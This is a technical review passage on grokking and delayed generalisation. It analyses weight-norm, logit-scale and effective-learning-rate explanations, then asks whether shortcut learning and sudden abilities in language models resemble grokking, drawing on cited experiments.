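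They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. Once a network had memorised its data, they rescaled all its weights after every step to hold their norm at ρ times its usual value at grokking. The table gives the median number of steps to grok for 16 networks per setting.

| Held norm ρ | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
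| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, and the time they took grew approximately as

T ∝ e^(αρ)

with α about 7.5. Truong and colleagues report that the norm changed the grokking time about 19-fold, but this compares the first row with the last. They fitted the law between ρ = 0.85 and 1.15, where it predicts a factor of e^(7.5 × 0.3), or about 9.5, and the measured factor is 9.0. Extended to 1.30, the law would predict a factor of 29.

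The results at high norms are also less reliable. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, a follow-up by the same first author, reports that networks held at ρ = 1.25 grokked after about 25,000 steps with 32-bit precision but had not grokked after 60,000 steps with 64-bit precision. At ρ = 1.15, both precisions gave nearly the same times. Rounding errors apparently sped up grokking at the higher norm, and they may also explain why the delay seems to grow more slowly than the law predicts at ρ = 1.30.

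The exponent was similar for four moduli between 41 and 71. A one-layer attention network followed a law of the same form, but its exponent was different, at about 15. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 in that network lengthened the median time from 718 steps to 73,966.

When Truong and colleagues changed the weight norm once, by up to 30% in either direction, and then let training continue freely, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal because the norm drifted back. Only holding the norm in place had a large effect. The follow-up tested whether the repeated rescaling itself caused the delay by continuing training from one saved state in several ways. At modulus 59, networks held at their current norm took 7,200 more steps to grok, and those held 15% higher took about 24,200. Both groups underwent the same repeated rescaling, so the difference must come from the value at which the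 norm was held.

Holding the norm fixed also cancels almost all of the weight decay, because the rescaling undoes the shrinking. So the loss gradient must have moved these networks to the generalising solution, although the derivation of the norm-ratio delay law sets that gradient to zero.

It is less clear that Truong and colleagues are right to call high norms a special state that weight decay cannot produce. None of their free runs with λ between 1 and 8 grokked at norms of 63–71, but they also measured grokking at about 63 with λ = 0.3, so weaker decay does reach the lower end of that range. In sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay. The norm at grokking also varied with the amount of training data in that task, so sparse parity is weaker evidence that the norm is a separate cause.

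### From the norm to the logits

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* separates the weight norm from the size of the logits by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature τ before computing the loss. A higher τ makes the network less confident without changing its weights.

At modulus 59, holding the weight norm 15% higher lengthened the median grokking time from 3,675 steps to 12,600. At this higher norm, a temperature of 1.5 cut the median to 4,700 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 cut it to 3,450. Restoring the logits to their original size removed an estimated 83% of the extra delay at this modulus and 89% at modulus 97. The temperature hardly affected how fast the networks memorised, so it did not simply speed up all learning.

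Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the size of the logits accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time. However, two combinations with average logit sizes of 23.9 and 24.9 took 3,675 and 5,938 steps to grok, a larger gap than the overall trend predicts. The logit sizes were measured at the moment of grokking, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment.

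With a squared-error loss, the same 15% increase in norm made grokking take only 1.7–1.9 times as long. The targets fix the size of the outputs, so larger logits can't explain this longer delay. The norm therefore affects the delay in at least two ways, and the follow-up identifies only one.

### When the softmax stops learning

Large logits can also stop training. The softmax computes probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by their sum. Suppose the right answer's logit is 25 higher than each of 112 wrong ones. The wrong answers' exponentials then add up to less than two billionths of the right answer's. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives 1, so the right answer's probability rounds to 1 and the computed loss is exactly zero. The part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit also becomes zero.

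Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when the collapse began, and using 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse. With less data, the collapse began before test accuracy improved at all. This may explain why the networks of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of the addition table, never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, although the network that Power and colleagues trained for a million steps did.

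To test this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. Networks trained on 40% of the table then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. Since the same networks had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax, this is good evidence that weight decay had helped partly by preventing a numerical failure.

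Prieto and colleagues also propose an explanation for the delay. After a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient points along the existing weights, and following that part makes the network more confident without changing its answers. When they removed it at every step, the networks generalised without first overfitting, in one case within 400 steps. The norm could still be a cause, because the remaining steps are at right angles to the weights and hardly change the norm, so the method also keeps it from growing, much as the clamp does.

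Limiting the outputs in another way has a similar effect. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yıldırım (2026) built a transformer that scales its internal activations and output weights to a fixed length. Without weight decay, this transformer grokked modular addition after about 820 epochs, compared with about 54,000 for a standard transformer. Adding weight decay of 1 delayed grokking to 2,400 epochs, whereas weight decay usually speeds it up.

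But fixing the scale of the logits is not enough. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) kept that scale at 10, used no weight decay and started the networks with features suited to modular arithmetic. All ten networks with fixed-length activations grokked, but none did in the three comparison groups of ten, two of which used standard kinds of normalisation and one of which used no normalisation. The successful design also depended on the task, working in only one of ten runs on subtraction modulo 113 and in none on addition modulo 59.

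### Generalising while the weights grow

Grokking with a rising norm also occurs without a modified softmax. *When Data Falls Short* reports that networks trained on modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay grokked while their norm rose continuously. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the norm of a network without weight decay kept rising as test accuracy first improved and later collapsed, so one couldn't tell from the norm's direction whether the network was getting better or worse.

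Weight decay can make grokking much more likely. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights on 80% of the table for addition modulo 10. Two of ten networks grokked without weight decay, nine of ten with a decay of 0.1, and none with a decay of 1.

A frequently cited counterexample is weaker than it looks. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with a loss term that rewarded larger weights. The weight norm rose and the networks still grokked. Truong and colleagues cite this as grokking without weight decay, but Golechha's listed settings include a decay of 0.01. In Golechha's second experiment, on film reviews, the norm fell as usual.

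The delay may depend on only part of the weight norm. In Kim's linear model, it depends on the weights that don't affect predictions on the training data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) estimated the norm of such weights in networks learning addition modulo 31. At the end of training, this norm was smaller in every setting that grokked than in any setting that only memorised. Early in training, however, no single threshold separated the two groups, which limits the measure's use for predicting grokking.

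For some tasks, the solution that generalises does not have the smallest weight norm. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm has weights 0.4 and 0.8. If the true rule ignores the first input, the correct weights are 0 and 1, which have a larger ℓ2 norm. Weight decay therefore favours the wrong solution, while ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, leads to the correct one.

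Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, showed that such penalties also produce grokking. They trained networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, using either ℓ1 regularisation or a penalty that favours weight matrices with few independent patterns. Both had the same effect on the delay as weight decay, and with the ℓ1 penalty the ordinary weight norm rose even as the networks generalised. Their theorem gives a late phase whose length is proportional to

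1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

for a broad class of penalties, so this relation isn't specific to the weight norm. What the penalties have in common is that each slowly favours some property of the weights, and the network generalises if that property suits the task.

### Circuits and representations at a matched norm

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, asked whether a network's structure matters more than the size of its weights. They trained a network until it grokked, removed the smallest weights (typically 60%), and reset the rest to their starting values. When they retrained this sparse network, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Full networks scaled down to the same starting norm still generalised late, as did equally sparse networks chosen by other methods.

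This experiment controls the norm only at the start, and when Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, the change soon wore off. The ordinary norms of all these networks later converged to similar values. The choice of which weights to keep also came from a network that had already solved the task. The result shows that a suitable structure can remove most of the delay, but the norm may still affect how long a network takes to find one.

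Minegishi and colleagues also took networks that had memorised their data and used training only to choose which weights to switch off. The networks reached 92% test accuracy with their remaining weights unchanged. Switching weights off also lowers the norm, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of weight size either.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked instead at the network's internal representation just before the output layer. Their measure, spectral entropy, describes how evenly the representation varies across its d possible directions. If p_k is the share of the total variance in direction k, it is

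H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d

The entropy equals 1 if all directions vary equally and 0 if only one varies. A representation that varies equally in 16 of 128 directions has an entropy of 0.57. In ten runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy always fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

They then mixed the representations to stop the entropy from falling, which delayed grokking by 5,020 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary runs, the delay was 8,304 steps, based on the 28 of 30 networks that grokked. A different norm therefore can't explain this delay. But mixing may disrupt learning in other ways, and a result at a matched norm doesn't show what changing the norm would do.

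Entropy also fell in simpler networks that never generalised, so falling entropy is not sufficient for grokking. Results on another measure suggest that compression may not always be necessary. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, networks that grokked quickly spread their representations of the input numbers over about 80 effective dimensions, compared with 23 in the standard networks at the same point in training. These dimensions were measured at the input layer, so the finding does not directly contradict the entropy result.

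### Norm or effective learning rate

The norm affects the delay much less in networks with LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Truong and colleagues trained attention networks with LayerNorm and found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across different amounts of data. Only the norm of the output layer, which sets the size of the logits, stayed within 3–5%. Fixing the norm of any one part of the network changed the grokking time by at most a factor of about two. When they removed LayerNorm, the exponential law appeared.

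*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) explains why weight decay works differently in normalised layers. If multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves its output unchanged, shrinking them can't make the function simpler. It does make each training step larger relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this ratio, the effective learning rate, matters more than the norm itself. For optimisers such as Adam it is

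effective learning rate = η / ‖w‖

and for plain gradient descent the norm in the denominator is squared.

Lyle and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on 20% of an addition table. When they regularly rescaled the weights to their starting norm, the network generalised quickly and consistently. Without rescaling, it needed strong weight decay to do so. In another experiment, they trained networks for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 then made the networks generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

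These experiments show that larger steps can trigger grokking, but rescaling also keeps the norm and the logits small, so we can't tell which of the three is responsible. Larger steps were also not always enough, because rescaled networks with LayerNorm failed to generalise until Lyle and colleagues added weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters. They attribute the failure to attention inputs so large that they made training difficult.

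In the table of clamp results, the networks held at ρ = 1.15 with a learning rate of 0.008 had an effective learning rate almost six times that of the networks held at ρ = 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001. They should have grokked sooner if the effective learning rate set the timescale, but they took 8,007 steps, compared with 1,492 for the networks at ρ = 0.85. So in these networks without attention or normalisation, the effective learning rate can't account for the effect of the norm. It still matters, since an eight-fold increase in the learning rate at a fixed norm cut the grokking time by a factor of 1.7–3.2.

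The evidence for transformers conflicts. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that raising the learning rate in common versions of AdamW also strengthens weight decay. In its experiments, larger outputs slowed grokking when the learning rate was reduced as the output scale rose, as Kumar and colleagues had done. Smaller outputs slowed grokking when the learning rate was constant, which kept the training steps comparable. This second result seems to contradict the temperature experiment, possibly because these networks could compensate for a smaller output scale by growing their weights, which the clamp prevents.

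To separate the explanations, researchers could take a transformer without LayerNorm that has memorised its data and continue training it in four ways:

1. Hold the norm at its usual value at grokking.
2. Hold it 15% higher, with the same learning rate.
3. Hold it 15% higher and raise the learning rate by 15%.
4. Do the same as in the third run, but also use a temperature that restores the original size of the logits.

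If the effective learning rate determines the delay, the third network should grok as soon as the first. If the size of the logits determines it, the third should still grok late and the fourth should grok as soon as the first. If even the fourth groks late, the weight norm must affect the delay in some other way. All four runs should use 64-bit numbers so that rounding errors don't affect the timing.

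This experiment would be pointless in a fully normalised network, where a larger norm has the same effect on training with Adam as a smaller learning rate. With squared error, the norm still affects the delay, but the fourth run isn't possible because the targets fix the size of the outputs.

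## Whether networks leave shortcuts as they leave memorisation

Small networks trained on arithmetic generalise sooner when their weights are held at a smaller norm. Truong and Truong expect weight decay to stop networks relying on shortcuts in much the same way. But a network that relies on a shortcut already does well on ordinary test data, so dropping the shortcut may bring little improvement. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression, in which relying on a shortcut can lower the loss on new data from the same source. Whether a network stops using a shortcut should therefore depend on why it learned the shortcut, and on whether the training data or the weight norm favours the core feature.

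### Why networks choose shortcuts

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two features, a core feature and a shortcut, mixed into 100 input numbers. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and weak in linear ones.

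For wide two-layer ReLU networks with kernel-like training, they derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the amplitude of the feature's signal and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore dominates once its amplitude is about 1.24 times that of the other. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

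In images, a feature's availability can be the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was a more reliable guide to the label. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Networks recognised birds on mismatched backgrounds more often when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took away the background's colour. Researchers can set availability before training, unlike simplicity defined as what a network learns first.

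Availability explains why a network starts with the shortcut, but not why it stays there. One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient fades. With two classes, each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the example's margin, which is positive if the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence. The value is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples a margin of 5, they pull about 75 times more weakly than at the start, so little gradient remains to teach the network the core feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

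Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient Starvation* that the effect can be permanent in kernel-like training. If two features are coupled, strengthening the dominant one lowers the network's final response to the other, even with weight decay. They illustrated this with two crescents of points that a straight line could only just separate. The network separated them along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one, and neither longer training nor weight decay changed this. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could no longer separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes.

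Pezeshki and colleagues also tried replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which keeps the network from becoming too confident. The task was to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, and gender was the shortcut. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. The penalty raised accuracy on the group where the network does worst from 40% to 83%. The researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, which may account for part of the gain. Still, smaller logits also shortened the delay in the grokking experiments that used a temperature, so overconfidence on the training data may help sustain both memorisation and shortcuts.

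Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that early learning speed can't fully explain shortcut learning, because it doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. They point to the solution that training approaches in the long run. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent with cross-entropy moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weight norm of all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. That solution can combine a shortcut with memorised exceptions.

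In their example, the core feature always gave the right label. The shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples and had ten times the amplitude, and the other 298 inputs were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached a training loss of about one billionth. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 epochs. It had used the shortcut to fit most of the training examples and the noise to memorise the rest.

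A network that used only the core feature would give every example the same margin, so Puli and colleagues designed losses that penalise margins above a chosen size. These losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 76–81% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 79–83% on CelebA. Puli and colleagues see the penalty on squared logits as another loss of this kind. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay together shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points, but the best network came from epoch 13. Larger values of both seem to have kept margins similar early in training, rather than slowly moving the network away from a shortcut.

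### What a shortcut costs in weight norm

The norm-hierarchy theory assumes that shortcuts need larger weights than core features, although Truong and Truong contradict themselves on this point. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a way to work out when the assumption holds, by comparing the squared weights that a linear model needs to rely on each kind of feature, including the weights that memorise any examples the feature gets wrong.

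Suppose every training example must have a margin of at least 1. A feature of amplitude A then needs a weight of 1/A, which costs 1/A² in squared norm. A shortcut of amplitude 10 costs 0.01, and a core feature of amplitude 1 costs 1. But the shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, so the model has to add 2 by memorising. It can do this through the noise in that example's input. If the noise has squared length σ² and hardly overlaps with the noise in other examples, adding a margin of m costs

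m² / σ²

With σ² = 80, each exception adds 4/80 = 0.05 to the shortcut strategy's penalty, which is 0.01 + 0.05k for k exceptions. This is 0.96 for 19 exceptions and 1.01 for 20, so the core feature has the lower penalty from 20 exceptions on. With no exceptions, the shortcut's penalty is a hundredth of the core feature's, however many examples there are.

A model doesn't have to choose one feature, and the cheapest solution in this example uses both. If there are many ordinary examples, so that memorising them would be too expensive, the shortcut supplies a share

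s = 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.05k)

of the output on them and the core feature supplies the rest. On a new counterexample the shortcut pulls the wrong way, so the output is 1 − 2s, where a positive value means the right answer.

| Exceptions in the training data | Cost of shortcut plus memorising | Cost of core feature | Shortcut's share in the cheapest mixture | Output on a new counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
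| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 99% | −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 | 66% | −0.32 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 5.01 | 1 | 17% | 0.67 |

The mixture changes gradually, but the answers on new counterexamples flip from wrong to right at 20 exceptions. This threshold resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, above which memorising incurs a larger weight-decay penalty than the general rule. A training set with 20 exceptions has 400 examples if 5% of them are exceptions, and 2,000 if 1% are. The strength of weight decay doesn't enter the calculation of either threshold.

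The parallel fails if the core feature is noisy, which is the case Sagawa and colleagues analysed. The model then has to memorise some examples even if it uses the core feature, and which feature has the lower total penalty depends on the proportion of exceptions. Suppose the model must memorise 10% of all examples if it uses the core feature and 5% if it uses the shortcut, with a penalty of 0.05 for each. For n examples, the total penalty is 1 + 0.005n with the core feature and 0.01 + 0.0025n with the shortcut. The shortcut's penalty stays lower, and more data of the same kind widens the gap.

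The same arithmetic raises the question of whether the shortcut is the maximum-margin solution in the example of Puli and colleagues. With about 100 exceptions and 298 noise inputs, memorising should require a squared weight norm of at least 100 × 4/298, or about 1.3, while the core feature requires only 1. Their theorem covers data with fewer exceptions or more noise inputs, where the shortcut solution does have the smaller norm. In their experiment, the model may have been far from the maximum-margin solution even after 50,000 epochs. If so, it would eventually have left the shortcut, but extremely slowly.

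Larger models also memorise more easily. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving extra weight to the rare groups. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. Removing examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size cut the error to 15.1%, although this left only 3.4% of the data. Stronger weight regularisation also reduced the large models' worst-group error, but it lowered their average accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the norm-hierarchy account of emergent abilities, which requires larger models to leave shortcuts more easily.

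Researchers could test the weight-norm account by adapting the ungrokking experiment. They would train a network on data with many exceptions to the shortcut until it relied on the core feature, then remove exceptions and continue training. If norm determines the outcome, the network should return to the shortcut once the exceptions fall below a certain number, and that number should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

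### Tests of the norm-hierarchy theory

Truong and Truong tested their theory on three image datasets. For the main one, they added a coloured border to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour for each of the ten classes. During training, the border had the right colour with probability ρ and a random wrong colour otherwise. They measured accuracy on photographs without borders. Most experiments used a small six-layer network trained for 200 epochs.

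With weight decay at 0.1, accuracy without borders fell as the cue became more reliable, from 78.2% at ρ = 0.5 to 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% (chance level) at 1. Truong and Truong explain the fall by saying that a stronger shortcut has a larger norm relative to the structured solution, so the network takes longer to leave it. In the norm-cost example, however, a more reliable shortcut needs a smaller norm because it leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. Gradient starvation predicts the same fall without referring to the norm. The result is good evidence that the number of exceptions matters, but it does not favour the norm-hierarchy theory over its rivals.

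Varying the weight decay is a more specific test. Of the theory's three regimes, only intermediate decay makes a network stop relying on the shortcut, so accuracy on examples where the shortcut doesn't help should be highest at intermediate decay. The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.95 and for the other two datasets.

| Network and data | Measure | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
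|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, coloured CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without borders | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation, coloured CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without borders | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 with batch normalisation, coloured CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without borders | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Small network, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% |
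| Small network, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.0% |

(Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal activations using averages over each batch of examples.)

The small network did best on CIFAR-10 under weak decay, where the theory predicts it should stay stuck. A figure caption in the paper puts the peak at intermediate decay, but the accuracies in the text contradict it. The delay was also not inversely proportional to weight decay, and Truong and Truong list this as the only failure among six predictions. Two of the five they count as confirmed, that stronger decay shrinks the weights more and that repeated runs give similar results, are not evidence about shortcuts.

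ResNet18 did show the predicted peak, both with and without batch normalisation. This is the best support for the theory outside arithmetic, though it comes from three values of weight decay and one random seed. Moderate weight decay often improves accuracy on photographs, so the peak might have appeared without any shortcut. Repeating the runs at ρ = 0.1, where the border colour carries no information about the class, would show how much of the peak depends on the border. Final accuracy also doesn't show whether a network first relied on the border and then abandoned it.

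Truong and Truong also tested their claim that the output layer stops using the shortcut first. In the small network at a weight decay of 0.1, the squared norm of the output layer fell 45% from its peak, compared with 31% for the first layer. But a layer can shrink without changing which feature it uses. They also describe the total norm in these runs inconsistently, as peaking and then falling in every run in one passage and as growing throughout in another.

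On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed at 7–9% whatever the weight decay, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The network relied on the background throughout training. In the text, Truong and Truong count one of four predictions as confirmed, but in a table they count two of six. The confirmed predictions concern the norm, which was smaller under stronger decay. The test may also have been too hard for this network, which started from random weights. If it never learned to recognise birds, it had no core feature to switch to. Larger networks already trained on other photographs reach worst-group accuracies above 70% with ordinary training.

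The CelebA test has the opposite weakness. Truong and Truong asked the network to detect smiling, with blond hair as the shortcut, whereas most studies ask for hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was less than four points below the average at every setting, so the network relied little on hair colour in the first place. The small differences between settings favour weak decay, yet the paper counts this ordering as a confirmed prediction. It also counts a peak at intermediate decay on CIFAR-10 as confirming the same theory. If both patterns count as successes, almost no result could contradict the prediction.

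Truong and Truong defend both results by saying that these datasets lack clean norm separation, so the theory correctly predicts no transition. But they introduced this condition to explain why the timing formula fails on images. Here they also use it to explain a missing transition, although they state that a delayed transition should occur even where the formula does not hold. It would be reasonable to treat the Waterbirds and CelebA results as inconclusive rather than as confirmation of the theory.

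### When counterexamples drive the network off a shortcut

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found networks that did stop using a shortcut late in training. Small transformers were given five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to tell whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, which matched the label in a fraction r of the training examples. A network counted as generalising if at some point it correctly answered all of a set of 2,048 examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

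Networks with two layers and two attention heads never generalised at r = 0.5, where the shortcut was useless. At r = 0.7, 43% of 30 runs generalised, and at r = 0.9, 77% did. In the successful runs at r = 0.9, the networks first got nearly all the counterexamples wrong. Accuracy on them began to rise after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, while accuracy on the other examples stayed high. One-layer, one-head networks generalised less often as r increased, with success rates of 33% at r = 0.5, 7% at r = 0.7 and 0% at r = 0.9.

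Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut fits most of the examples confidently, the gradients from those examples fade and the remaining counterexamples dominate training. This fading can help the network learn the core feature when there are counterexamples, but if the shortcut fits every example, no training signal remains for learning that feature.

As evidence, they measured the average gradient of the counterexamples and that of the other examples. At r = 0.9 the counterexample gradient was 8.8 times as large in the one-layer, one-head networks and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer, two-head ones. But we would also expect a ratio near nine from a network that is stuck. If training has settled, the two groups' total gradients must cancel. Since nine times as many examples fit the shortcut, the average counterexample gradient must then be nine times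 as large and point the opposite way. The one-layer networks fit this description almost exactly, since their two gradients were nearly opposite. At r = 0.7 the same calculation gives 2.33, and the measured value was 2.37. A large ratio therefore can't by itself explain why a network leaves the shortcut.

Alternatively, the shortcut may be a first step towards the rule. The largest number is one of the five in the sum, so a network that has learned whether that number is odd or even has part of the answer. This would resemble the targets of Abbe and colleagues, where learning an easy part makes a harder part easier to find. It would also fit a result from a version with three possible labels and the first number as the shortcut. Two-layer networks did well when the shortcut was right either more often or less often than chance, but none generalised when it was right only as often as chance.

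These runs look like grokking on a plot, but the networks seem to generalise for a different reason. Before they generalise, they still get the counterexamples in the training data wrong, so there is plenty of training loss left to reduce. Weight decay doesn't seem to cause the change either. When Chou and Hoang raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks still generalised at r = 0.9, but 15 of these later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. If the general rule needed smaller weights, stronger decay should have helped the networks keep it.

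Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. A second layer helps in fewer settings than an unbalanced shortcut does. When the label had three values and the shortcut used the largest number, one-layer networks reached a success rate of 50%, while no two-layer network exceeded 27%.

### Core features that networks learn but do not use

A network that relies on a shortcut may already have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with backgrounds that matched the bird in 95% of the images. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. It rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks started from pretraining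 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they probably already represented useful features of birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder picture. When the digit perfectly predicted the label, the networks relied on it and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the networks' last internal features, using data in which the digit was no longer informative. This classifier identified the harder picture's class with high accuracy when the picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It did much less well when the picture was a car or truck from CIFAR-10, unless the networks' original training data had included some images whose digit did not match the label.

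This suggests correcting for shortcuts by retraining only the network's last layer on a small set of balanced examples, which takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues report that, on standard tests, this matches or beats methods that need much more compute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines why it works so well. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening, which transforms features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, makes linear classifiers of this kind more robust to shortcuts.

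Last-layer retraining could also clarify the tests on coloured CIFAR-10. If a linear classifier recovered the objects equally well from networks trained with weak and intermediate decay, weight decay would have changed only how much the networks used the border. If it recovered them better after intermediate decay, the networks would have learned better features.

The success of this remedy suggests that leaving a shortcut is rather unlike grokking. In the late-switch account of grokking, the network has to change its features before it can generalise, whereas many networks that rely on shortcuts only need to reweight features they already have. They also need new information about which feature to rely on, which the balanced examples provide, while a grokking network improves on the same training examples that it fitted long before.

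## Whether sudden abilities are a form of delayed generalisation

Whether a sudden ability in a language model is a case of grokking depends on how well the model did on its training examples before the jump. "Sudden" can mean either that the ability appears within a short stretch of one model's training or that smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

A jump in ability during training counts as grokking only if it follows a period in which the model succeeds on examples it has seen but fails on new examples of the same kind. A jump that appears as model size increases counts only if the models just below the threshold size finish training in that state, and they should gain the ability if training continues. If they also fail on examples they have seen, they haven't learned the task yet, and larger models may simply have learned it faster.

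### What happens during a plateau

Sparse parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier, gave an early demonstration that a network can make progress while its loss curve is flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network show no improvement for a long time and then solve the task abruptly. With k relevant bits out of n, the number of steps grows as a power of n, and the exponent is larger for larger k. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that SGD gradually strengthens the right combination of bits without any visible change in the loss or error rate. Training is therefore not a random search, although a random search could produce a similar curve because there are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50.

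Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, followed this process inside small transformers. Each attention head has an attention pattern, the set of weights that determine how much every position draws on the tokens before it. In the main task, the network had to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. If the input starts with 3, 5 and 14, the correct output starts with 3 (a copy of the first number), 8 and 2. Each output depends on at most two of the 16 input numbers, so the best attention pattern is sparse, with nearly all its weight on a few tokens.

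Training went through four overlapping stages:

1. Within about 50 steps, the outputs became repetitive, with about 80% of them equal to the next one. The network's internal representations of different positions also became almost parallel.
2. The network learned the first output, which only requires copying, but did badly on the rest.
3. Between about steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the right positions rose steadily while the loss barely fell.
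4. The loss dropped abruptly, and the share of attention on the right positions eventually reached about 80%.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was delaying learning by multiplying the attention at the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the network learn sooner, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn later. A network that started with the embeddings and attention layer of a trained network had no significant plateau. Networks that started with only the trained embeddings or only the trained feed-forward layer still had a plateau.

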